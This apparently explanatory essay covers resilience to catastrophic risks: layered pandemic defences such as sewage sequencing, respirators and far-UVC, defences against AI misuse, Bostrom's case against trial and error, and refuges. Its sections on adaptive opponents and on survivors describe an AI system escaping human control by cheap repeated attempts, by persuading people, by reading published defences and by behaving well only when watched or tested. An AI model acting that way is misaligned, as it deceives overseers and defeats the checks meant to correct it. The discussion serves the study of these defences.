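If precautions prevent half of the infections, the vaccine arrives 58 days before the virus would have reached everyone. That isn't enough time to vaccinate the world. A year after the first COVID-19 injections outside trials, about half of the world's people had completed a first course, and fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received at least one dose. If precautions prevent 65% of infections, the vaccine arrives more than seven months ahead, and if they prevent over 75%, the outbreak ends without a vaccine.

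Reducing vulnerability to a contagious disease also reduces the hazard, because people who avoid infection don't infect others. The gains are small at first and become very large near the threshold for stopping an outbreak. That threshold is higher for more contagious viruses. If each case would otherwise infect ten people, precautions would have to prevent more than 90% of infections.

### Detection, masks and clean air

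Earlier detection gives people more time to take precautions. Doctors may miss a new disease until many patients are seriously ill, especially if it spreads before symptoms appear. Most laboratory tests find only the pathogens they were designed to detect. Esvelt proposes reading all the genetic material in samples, such as sewage, and searching for any sequence that becomes exponentially more common. This could reveal a virus that nobody had listed as a danger.

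A monitoring system that detected an outbreak when a tenth as many people were infected would raise the alarm 3.3 doublings earlier, or about ten days in the fast outbreak above. That does little for a vaccine that takes 100 days, but it helps if people already have masks. Somebody also has to act on the alarm. Gharbia, Sundaram and James stress in *Seeing the Signal Before the Storm* that the early signals lie in separate systems and people need to be able to interpret them together.

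Protective equipment is the second part of the plan. In 2020 even rich countries ran short of masks for nurses. Esvelt wants governments to give every essential worker a comfortable, durable, proven respirator, because he thinks societies would collapse if the people who provide food, water, electricity, policing and health care were unwilling or unable to work. At an assumed $100 each, respirators for 10 million workers would cost $1 billion. They would work against almost any airborne pathogen, and a government could buy them years in advance.

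Cleaner indoor air would protect everyone else too, without any cooperation from the people in the room. Baker and Haddon preferred this kind of measure. Lerner, Mainelis and colleagues (2025), in *Managing infectious aerosols to counter engineered pandemics*, add that equipment that is always on can slow an outbreak before anyone notices it. Attackers also can't learn from it which pathogens a government fears most, as they might from a vaccine stockpile.

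Engineers measure clean air in "air changes per hour". They rate a filter or lamp by the amount of fresh air that would reduce live virus equally. In a well-mixed room, doubling the rate roughly halves the virus in the air, so raising it from two changes an hour to 12 would cut the virus to about a sixth. Lerner and colleagues cite a university with a tuberculosis outbreak that increased ventilation to 14 or 15 changes an hour and had 97% fewer infections among close contacts. Open windows can achieve such rates, but few people would keep them open in a cold winter, and heating all that air is expensive.

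Far-UVC lamps are a possible alternative. They emit short-wavelength ultraviolet light that kills microbes but hardly penetrates human skin or eyes, so people can stay in the room. Esvelt expects ceiling lamps to remove over 90% of pathogens from air and surfaces within seconds. According to *Determinants of Microbial Resistance to Far-UVC 222 nm in Healthcare Pathogens*, a May 2026 review, low doses work against respiratory viruses with a fatty envelope, such as influenza and coronaviruses. Bacterial spores are much tougher, but that matters less for pandemics because anthrax, the best-known spore weapon, hardly ever spreads from person to person.

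The evidence from ordinary buildings is thinner. *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections*, published in June 2026, reports a six-month trial in which care homes with the lamps had fewer infections that needed hospital treatment. But the researchers did not assign homes at random. Homes with lamps only in the common rooms also did better than homes with lamps in both common and residents' rooms, which is odd if the lamps caused the improvement. The researchers want a larger, randomised trial.

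The American body that sets workplace limits recently raised its eight-hour exposure limit for UV-C222 light about sevenfold for eyes and twentyfold for skin, according to *Efficacy of continuous UV-C222 exposure of Candida auris, methicillin-resistant Staphylococcus aureus*. Lerner and colleagues still see open questions about the effects of years of exposure. For now, in rooms where people spend much of their day, they prefer air cleaners and older ultraviolet lamps that shine only on the air near the ceiling.

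These measures could stop a pandemic together even if none could alone. If masks prevented half of all infections and cleaner air prevented half of the rest, 25% would remain, and each case in the example above would infect one other person. Testing that prevented a fifth of the remainder would make the outbreak shrink. This assumes that the measures fail independently and that people use them everywhere they meet, including at home. No country has equipped its buildings and workers on this scale, so the calculation shows what might be possible rather than what any government could do today.

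### Defending against people who misuse AI

AI can harm people when somebody misuses it or when the system itself acts against human interests. Defenders against misuse usually know what they have to protect. For example, a criminal who uses an AI model to write malicious software still has to get into a bank's computers, and the bank can make them harder to break into.

Bengio and colleagues surveyed such defences and called them "uneven and largely untested". Computer security is furthest ahead. Companies can require a second proof of identity at login, divide networks so that an intruder can't move from one part to the next, and keep offline backups to rebuild from. Their plans for responding to break-ins are relatively mature. Software that detects AI-generated images and text is at a much earlier stage. Even for the mature measures, Bengio and colleagues found little evidence on how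 well they work when attackers use AI, since most of the survey's examples come from dangers that predate it.

Efforts to make society more resilient to AI have also received little money. Private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024, while Britain's AI Security Institute offered up to £4 million in grants for protecting societal systems, and a fund set up by Microsoft and OpenAI had $2 million. The OpenAI Foundation's pledge of $25 billion is far larger, but it covers other causes as well as "technical solutions to AI resilience". Companies tend to spend less on security than would be best for everyone, because securing their systems also protects customers and suppliers who don't pay for that protection.

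A weakness in one place can also undo work elsewhere. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports were soon ready to reopen, but flights were still delayed because airline staff couldn't get to work by road or rail. Similarly, a hospital with excellent security may have to close if its electricity supplier is not as well protected.

Governments can't easily tell how vulnerable they are, a problem that critics raised long ago about vulnerability to natural hazards. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose a way to measure it for AI. They adapt methods from disaster research to assess a country under three headings:

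- **Vulnerability** covers background conditions such as poverty, the state of public health and reliance on digital services.
- **Coping capacity** means the resources for responding to a shock, such as trained security staff and stocks of medicine.
- **Adaptive capacity** means longer-term policies, such as security standards for power grids and the screening of DNA orders.

A company could use the results before releasing a model in a country, and a government could use them to decide what to fix first. Gandhi and colleagues tried the method on Australia and found room for larger medical stockpiles, screening of purchases that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and better government security practices. They did not give the country an overall score because they had no agreed standard of adequate resilience to compare it with. The results also depend on how much weight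 each indicator gets, which is hard to decide because few AI-related shocks have occurred.

The Australian test drew much of its biological data from the Global Health Security Index, whose link with COVID-19 outcomes is still disputed. A country could therefore raise its AI resilience score by improving on measures that may predict little about how it would fare. The framework also counts the presence of terrorist groups as vulnerability, although in the UN's terms they are part of the hazard. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) extends the framework to companies' contributions and to AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The framework's scores are best treated as a checklist until somebody compares them with the damage that real incidents cause.

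### Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

The same AI model can often help both attackers and defenders. A program that finds security holes can help a company close them or a thief use them. Bengio and colleagues say research so far leaves it uncertain which side benefits more, and the balance probably differs between computer security and biology.

Software defenders have one large advantage because they can search their own code before anyone else sees it. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and an AI tool can find 90 of them. If the owner uses the tool first and repairs all 90, an attacker with the same tool finds nothing. But if the attacker's tool finds a different 90, including nine of the ten left unrepaired, the attacker can exploit those nine. The benefit of searching first therefore depends heavily on how much different people's discoveries overlap. The duplicates in Anthropic's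 ledger suggest that repairing the flaws one model finds would remove many of those attackers would find.

The owner still has to make the repairs, however, and in Project Glasswing the maintainers of open-source projects fell far behind the large companies. Finding flaws has become easier more quickly than fixing them has. AI may also help with the repairs. Bengio and colleagues point to a project of DARPA, the US military's research agency, to automatically convert old programs into a programming language that rules out a whole class of common errors. Google says that in 2025 its security tool Big Sleep directly foiled an attempt to exploit a flaw. Machines that nobody updates any more, such as old hospital equipment, will stay vulnerable whatever the tools can do.

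In the short run, this helps attackers who target small organisations, but it helps defenders at large companies that have the staff to act. Over several years, defenders in general could gain, because a repaired flaw stays repaired. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats work on current AI cyberthreats as preparation for the next generation of them, and recommends building AI systems that specialise in defence.

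The balance between attackers and defenders looks worse in biology. Bengio and colleagues cite one study that suggests attackers already have the advantage and that AI may increase it. AI can help design vaccines, but design was quick in 2020. The first volunteer received an experimental COVID-19 vaccine about two months after Chinese scientists published the genome, and most of the next nine months went on testing and production. Even instant design would therefore save little time unless AI also shortened trials and sped up production. Masks and air filters avoid this delay because people can make and install them before an attack, without knowing which pathogen it will involve.

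### Opponents that adapt

Terrorists can look for weak points that defenders missed, and so could an AI system trying to escape human control. Some critics conclude that hardening targets only shifts attacks to less protected ones. Others reply that defences still make attacks slower, more expensive and more likely to fail.

After American airports began to screen all passengers in 1973, hijacking attempts in the United States fell from about 30 in 1972 to a few the next year. In a 1993 study, the economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found that metal detectors had reduced hijackings but that other kinds of hostage-taking had increased. Similarly, fortifying American embassies reduced attacks on the buildings but increased assassinations of officials elsewhere. The United States and Cuba also agreed in 1973 to prosecute or return hijackers, so screening may not account for the whole decline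 in hijackings. Even so, the evidence suggests that attackers switch to other methods but don't fully make up for the one they have lost.

The value of hardening depends on how much an attacker loses with each failed attempt. Suppose better defences cut an attack's chance of success from 50% to 5%. The attacker then needs 20 attempts on average instead of two. A gang that needs a month to prepare each attempt would take 20 months instead of two, and many gangs would give up. A program that can try once a minute would take only 20 minutes.

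Hardening the target and catching the attacker work much better together than either does alone. If one failed attempt in five ends with an arrest, the chance that the gang ever succeeds falls from 83% to 21%. An AI system weakens both defences, because its attempts take little effort and shutting down one copy doesn't stop another on a different computer. It might also persuade people to help it, read about the defences in advance and behave well while anybody is watching. The monitoring weakness that METR and Redwood Research found at OpenAI shows that this is a practical problem even with systems that people still control.

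Gruetzemacher (2026) is more hopeful in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*. Most work on loss of control tries to prevent it, usually by giving AI systems goals that match human ones. Gruetzemacher argues that this has left resilience neglected, although it is easier to make progress on now. Resilience requires neither slowing AI development, which is politically contentious, nor working out how to give AI the right goals, which may not happen in time. For example, engineers could fit power stations with a physical off switch that no software can override. Governments could store enough food and medicine for the public to survive if officials had to turn off networks or electricity to stop an AI system.

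Such measures answer part of the adaptation problem. A system that can try a million passwords a second gains nothing from its speed if the last step requires a person to turn a key. Defenders would only have to make sure the system needed a person at that point, without having to outthink it. But they would have to find every such point, and the people holding the keys could be deceived. Gruetzemacher accepts that persuasion would remain a risk and says it is unclear which organisation could run so large a programme. Gruetzemacher also says that no state has yet acted on the research into feeding people after a global catastrophe. Resilience may look politically easy partly because it requires nothing of AI companies.

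There is good evidence that defences gain time against human attackers, whose time is limited and who can go to prison. The evidence is much weaker for an AI system that is more capable than the people defending against it. No one has tested defences against such a system. The nearest equivalent is OpenAI's use of AI agents to search its own restricted environments for ways out, but those agents were working for the company, and its staff could switch them off.

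## What follows if recovery is impossible

When controls at the source and defences both fail, people normally treat the injured, rebuild and change the rules. Much of disaster policy depends on changing the rules. One of the Sendai Framework's four priorities for action calls on governments to "Build Back Better", and UNDRR's *Build back better* (2017) defines this as using recovery and reconstruction to make communities more resilient. UNDRR's *Recovery* (2017) includes avoiding or reducing future risk in its definition of recovery, so a town that rebuilt exactly what it had lost would not have fully recovered in the UN's sense.

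Japan has revised its building code more than ten times in the past hundred years. A major revision in 1981 introduced new methods of designing against earthquakes. The 1995 Kobe earthquake killed 6,437 people, but buildings that met the 1981 standard made up only 3% of those that collapsed, according to the World Bank's *Making the built environment more resilient*. The share was low partly because many of the city's buildings were older. But if 30% of all buildings met the new standard, they would still have collapsed only about one-fourteenth as often as the rest.

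The Kobe earthquake also showed that a good code for new buildings does little for old ones. The government began to promote strengthening existing buildings, and by 2013 it counted 82% of homes as earthquake-resistant. GFDRR, a disaster-reduction fund run by the World Bank, calls the earthquake a "wakeup call" that led Japan to make nearly all its schools safer.

Japan could learn from the Kobe earthquake because most of the country was intact. Engineers came to study the wreckage, and a working government changed the building code. After an existential catastrophe, either nobody would be left to revise the code or the survivors would have lost the means to act on what they had learned.

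### Bostrom's argument against trial and error

Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that people cannot manage such dangers by trial and error. Humanity's habits and institutions for dealing with danger developed in response to repeated hazards, such as epidemics, wars and industrial accidents. People saw what happened, limited the damage and adjusted. Humanity would not get the chance to adjust after an existential catastrophe, so it has to foresee the danger and accept the sacrifices of acting early. Bostrom added that people may find it hard to take seriously a kind of disaster that nobody has witnessed.

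Before the first atomic test in 1945, Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific leader of the Manhattan Project, ordered a study of whether the explosion could start a chain reaction in the atmosphere. The physicists concluded that it would not, and they were right. Nine years later, American scientists underestimated Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific, because they thought one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. The bomb exploded with about two and a half times the expected force and spread fallout over inhabited islands. The scientists could correct that mistake in later designs, but nobody could have corrected the 1945 study if it had wrongly declared the test safe.

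Bostrom concedes in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* that few institutions can get their precautions right the first time. Officials who handle precautions badly may use speculative dangers to justify aggression, costly security bureaucracies or limits on civil liberties, and could increase the risk.

His argument against waiting for a disaster is convincing, but it does not show which early action to take. A government could act early by banning work on a pathogen, or by buying respirators or storing food.

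### How small annual risks add up

A town that floods badly once in a thousand years can treat the flood as a rare misfortune and rebuild. For a catastrophe that can happen only once, what matters is the chance of getting through every year without it. If the annual chance is *a*, and is the same every year whatever happened before, then:

**risk over *n* years = 1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ**

| Annual chance | Risk over 10 years | Risk over 100 years | Risk over 1,000 years |
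|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Britain's 2006 Stern Review on the economics of climate change assumed a 0.1% annual chance of human extinction when it calculated how much weight to give the future. Bostrom points out that this amounts to 9.5% a century. In an informal 2008 poll of mainly academic experts, the median guess was a 19% chance of extinction by 2100, or about 0.23% a year, but the people polled may not have been representative.

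Keeping the century's risk below 1% requires a combined annual risk of about 0.01% from all hazards. Ten independent hazards at 0.01% a year each would raise the century's risk to 9.5%.

Nobody could confirm from experience that a safeguard meets this standard. As a rule of thumb, *n* years without an event show, with 95% confidence, only that the annual chance is below about 3/*n*. Lowering that bound to 0.01% would take 30,000 years without an event. The 81 years since the first nuclear explosion rule out only annual chances above about 3.7%. Even that is weaker evidence than it seems, because people can only look back on a history that humanity survived.

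Calculating the risk does not fully solve the problem, because the calculation may be wrong. Suppose engineers put the annual chance of a disaster at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that their analysis has a serious flaw and the true figure is 1%. The possible flaw then contributes 0.01% a year, which is a hundred times the engineers' estimate and uses up the whole allowance for all hazards combined.

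Accumulation also affects how much a delay helps. If a hazard has an annual chance of 0.1%, delaying it by ten years lowers the risk over a century only from 9.5% to 8.6%. If people use those ten years to build defences that halve the annual chance afterwards, the risk falls to 4.4%. However, the danger may be concentrated in a short period. A technology that carried a 1% annual risk for its first decade and almost none later would produce about the same total over the century. People could remove most of that risk by having defences ready before the decade began.

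### Whether irreversibility favours the source

If nobody can recover from a hazard, it seems natural for policy to concentrate on its source. *Civilisation Resilience* (Lawrence, 2023), a guide for engineers, gives the usual order of priority as prevention, then response, then resilience, all else being equal.

The three-layer equation, *p = c × g × e*, does not support this inference. Because extinction is irreversible, the loss attached to *p* is larger, which raises the value of halving any of the three factors. The increase is the same for halving *c*, the chance of a catastrophe, as for halving *g*, the chance that it becomes global.

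It also narrows prevention's lead over resilience. In the table below, *c*, *g* and *e* are 0.02, 0.5 and 0.01, as in the earlier example. A catastrophe that stays local is a loss of 1 unit, and a global one is a loss of 100. Each cell shows how much a halving would reduce expected loss.

| Loss from extinction | Halve *c* (prevention) | Halve *g* (response) | Halve *e* (resilience) |
|---|---|---|---|
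| 1,000 units | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.045 |
| 1,000,000 units | 50.5 | 50.5 | 50.0 |

If extinction is ten times as bad as a global catastrophe, prevention is worth about twelve times as much as resilience, because prevention also averts the disasters from which people would have recovered. If extinction is ten thousand times as bad, it accounts for nearly all the expected loss, and the three halvings are worth almost the same. Someone who thinks irreversibility matters enormously should therefore care more about shelters and food stores than an ordinary disaster planner does.

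Irreversibility favours preventing a hazard at its source when people can do little to improve response and resilience, as may be true of mirror bacteria. Planners can only tell whether this is the case by examining the defences against each hazard, because the size of the stakes does not determine it.

Prevention and response also have the advantage that people can test them. Officials can send disguised orders to DNA suppliers and try out epidemic plans on ordinary outbreaks, but nobody can try out the last layer on a real global catastrophe. That is a reason to trust estimates of *e* less, though a planner who distrusts them might equally decide to build a larger reserve.

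### Whether survivors could rebuild

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call the chance of permanent collapse an open and important question. Strengthening the last layer could be especially valuable if civilisation usually failed to recover from a collapse, but if survivors nearly always rebuilt, it would make more sense to concentrate on hazards that could kill them too.

The answer also depends on what counts as recovery. Sundaram and Mani quote the Future of Life Institute's definition, under which a disaster is existential if it kills much of humanity and leaves the survivors unable to regain current living standards. By that definition, a disaster that killed much of humanity would be existential even if the survivors lived peacefully in farming villages but never industrialised again.

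Bostrom expects that people would eventually rebuild even after a nuclear war, and thinks anyone who predicts permanent collapse needs to explain what would prevent recovery. He mentions three possibilities: the permanent loss of a critical resource, an irreversible decline in the human gene pool, or a discovery that nobody can erase and that lets tiny groups bring down civilisation. Instructions for an engineered virus might be such a discovery, although survivors would need working laboratories to use them.

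Fuel is the resource of most concern. Industrial societies grew by burning easily reached coal and oil, and people have since used up much of that supply. Bostrom worried in 2002 that a primitive society might therefore be unable to recover, but added that surviving records of modern technology could make recovery easier. Ruined cities would also contain refined steel and copper, which the first industrialists had to extract from ore. Survivors would still need fuel, though, and nobody has shown whether they could industrialise on wood, water power and the remaining coal.

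The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people in the mid-fourteenth century, yet kingdoms, universities and trade continued. The comparison is only partial, because most Europeans then grew food, with tools that a village blacksmith could make. In rich countries today, only a few per cent of workers farm, and they depend on fuel, fertiliser and spare parts from far away.

The research on food is more developed. In 2022 Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues combined models of climate, crops and fisheries to study what would happen if soot from burning cities blocked sunlight after a nuclear war. They estimated that more than five billion people could die of hunger after a war between the United States and Russia. That would be the worst disaster in history, but more than two billion people would still be alive.

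David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce argued in their book *Feeding Everyone No Matter What* that people could replace lost harvests with food that needs little sunlight, such as mushrooms grown on dead trees. In 2024 Florian Jehn and colleagues calculated that seaweed farms in tropical seas could expand within 9 to 14 months to produce the equivalent of 45% of the world's food demand, counting animal feed and biofuel. Their calculations cover biology and engineering, but getting close to these results would also require people in a starving world to keep order, share supplies and build equipment quickly, and nobody knows whether they would.

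Preparation may at least be cheap. Lawrence cites an estimate that protecting the world's electricity grids against solar storms and similar threats would cost $100 billion, while preparing to meet basic needs without electricity might cost up to $50 million. Even if protecting the grids removed the whole risk of collapse and preparing removed only a tenth of it, preparing would reduce the risk 200 times as much per dollar. These effectiveness figures are only illustrative, but preparation would still be the better option to fund first even if it worked far less well.

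Researchers disagree more about refuges. According to Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, Karim Jebari proposed isolated, self-sufficient underground refuges that are permanently occupied, while Nick Beckstead argued that more shelters would add little, since submarine crews, isolated peoples and existing shelters already provide much of the benefit. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, public health researchers in New Zealand, considered whole countries as refuges instead. In a 2020 study, they scored 20 island states on how well each could preserve a technological society through an extreme pandemic, and ranked Australia, New Zealand and Iceland highest. A country with farms, power stations and hundreds of thousands of people would preserve far more skills than a bunker could.

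### Survivors of a pathogen and survivors of a hostile AI

Most pathogens reach people through other people, so isolation can protect them. During the influenza pandemic of 1918, the governor of American Samoa kept out ships that might carry the disease, and nobody there died of it. In nearby Western Samoa, a ship from New Zealand landed sick passengers, and about a fifth of the population died. A virus that caused human extinction directly would have to reach even the most isolated groups, perhaps by spreading for a long time before anyone fell ill.

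A virus that killed 99.9% of the world's eight billion people would leave eight million alive, though scattered and short of nearly everything. Having many refuges also helps. If a virus had a 90% chance of getting into each of 100 independent refuges, the chance of it getting into all of them would be about 0.003%. Refuges that shared a supply ship would be much less safe. Mirror bacteria might defeat isolation altogether, because they could spread through soil, water and wildlife and damage the crops a refuge needed.

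If an AI system sought out survivors and could find and break into one refuge, it could probably do the same to the others, so 100 refuges might be little safer than one. It could also read any published plans. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest that permanently staffed refuges might still help, because they would work even after infrastructure and social order had broken down. But if the AI system were searching for them, their secrecy would probably matter more than their supplies.

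Many AI disasters would leave most people alive. If criminals used AI to shut down electricity across a continent for months, stored food and spare parts would save many lives. But an AI system might also take permanent control without killing many people. Bostrom counts a future that is dismal and beyond repair as an existential catastrophe even if humanity survives, and no shelter protects against that. The last layer therefore offers much less protection against an AI system that people cannot control than against most pathogens, which strengthens the case for preventing anyone from building such a system.

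### What smaller disasters and near misses can teach

One reply to Bostrom is that people could learn from smaller catastrophes before a final one. A critic at the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies argued that a disaster is much more likely to kill a large part of humanity than all of it. Bostrom allows that a major catastrophe might one day make people take existential risk seriously, but he calls that the worst possible way to learn.

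South Korea learned from a much smaller disaster. In 2015 a traveller brought in MERS, a lung disease caused by a coronavirus. It infected 186 people and killed 38. The government then changed the law to let officials approve new tests quickly in an emergency. In February 2020 they approved a COVID-19 test within weeks of the country's first case.

People can learn from near misses before anyone dies, as long as they share them. In 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misunderstood their clearance and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but other airlines did not hear about it. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. In 1976 the United States opened a confidential system for reporting such incidents across the industry. Governments have learned from near misses with nuclear war too. The United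 States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications link less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

People can also draw the wrong lesson from a near miss. Foam broke off the fuel tank during many space shuttle launches without causing a disaster, and NASA managers came to regard it as a maintenance problem. In 2003 a piece of foam fatally damaged the shuttle *Columbia*.

Small events are useful guides only if they have the same causes as large ones. The SARS escapes showed how a worse virus might leave a laboratory. The AI companies' pauses in 2026 followed incidents that did limited damage, so trial and error can still work to some extent with present systems. But an AI system that behaved well only when it detected a test would falsely reassure its developers. Kalra and colleagues warned that mirror bacteria might provide no small event to learn from.

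### When stopping a technology is also irreversible

Stopping a technology can also cause permanent losses. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Germany began closing its nuclear power stations sooner than planned. This removed a small chance of a large accident, but in a 2019 working paper, the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the closures caused about 1,100 additional deaths a year, mostly through air pollution from the coal plants that replaced part of the lost electricity.

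How much a long delay matters depends on whose losses count. Bostrom noted in 2002 that if the aim is for people now alive to enjoy radically better medicine and longer lives, even a safe transition to advanced technology that took eighty years would come too late, since almost all of them would be dead. He did not endorse this aim. His later work gives equal weight to people who live at different times, so a brief delay does little harm if it makes the future safer. However, he counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe in its own right, so a permanent ban is a very different policy from a fifty-year one.

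The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained in 1974 why irreversibility is a reason to wait. They were writing about developing wild land, but the reasoning is general. Suppose that releasing a new technology has an equal chance of bringing 100 units of benefit or 80 units of irreversible harm. Releasing it now is worth 10 units on average. If society first waits for research to establish which it will be, it can release the technology only if it turns out to be beneficial. Even if the delay reduces the benefit by 5 units, waiting is worth 47.5 units on average. Waiting has no such advantage if the research would reveal nothing.

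This calculation assumes that society can lift the restriction once it has its answer. If the restriction might become permanent, waiting is worth less. In this example, waiting would still be better than releasing the technology now unless the chance of permanence exceeded 79%. If the possible harm were only 20 units, releasing it now would be worth 40 units, and a 16% chance of permanence would be enough to make waiting worse. The case for accepting a restriction that may never end is therefore strongest when the possible harm is very large.

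Scientists have lifted restrictions before. In 1974 leading American biologists called for a pause in some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers met at Asilomar in California the next year to agree on precautions, and the US government issued guidelines in 1976. Officials later relaxed the guidelines as experience showed that most of the work was safe. The pause was narrow, and it was meant to last only until researchers agreed on how to do the experiments safely.

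Broader controls are harder to lift, especially worldwide surveillance, which a repressive regime could use to stay in power. Governments therefore have a reason to prefer narrow bans, fund research that could justify ending them, and set dates for reviewing them. An automatic expiry date would be riskier than a review date, because a ban on mirror bacteria could lapse while legislators were busy with something else, and a single laboratory could then cause irreversible harm.
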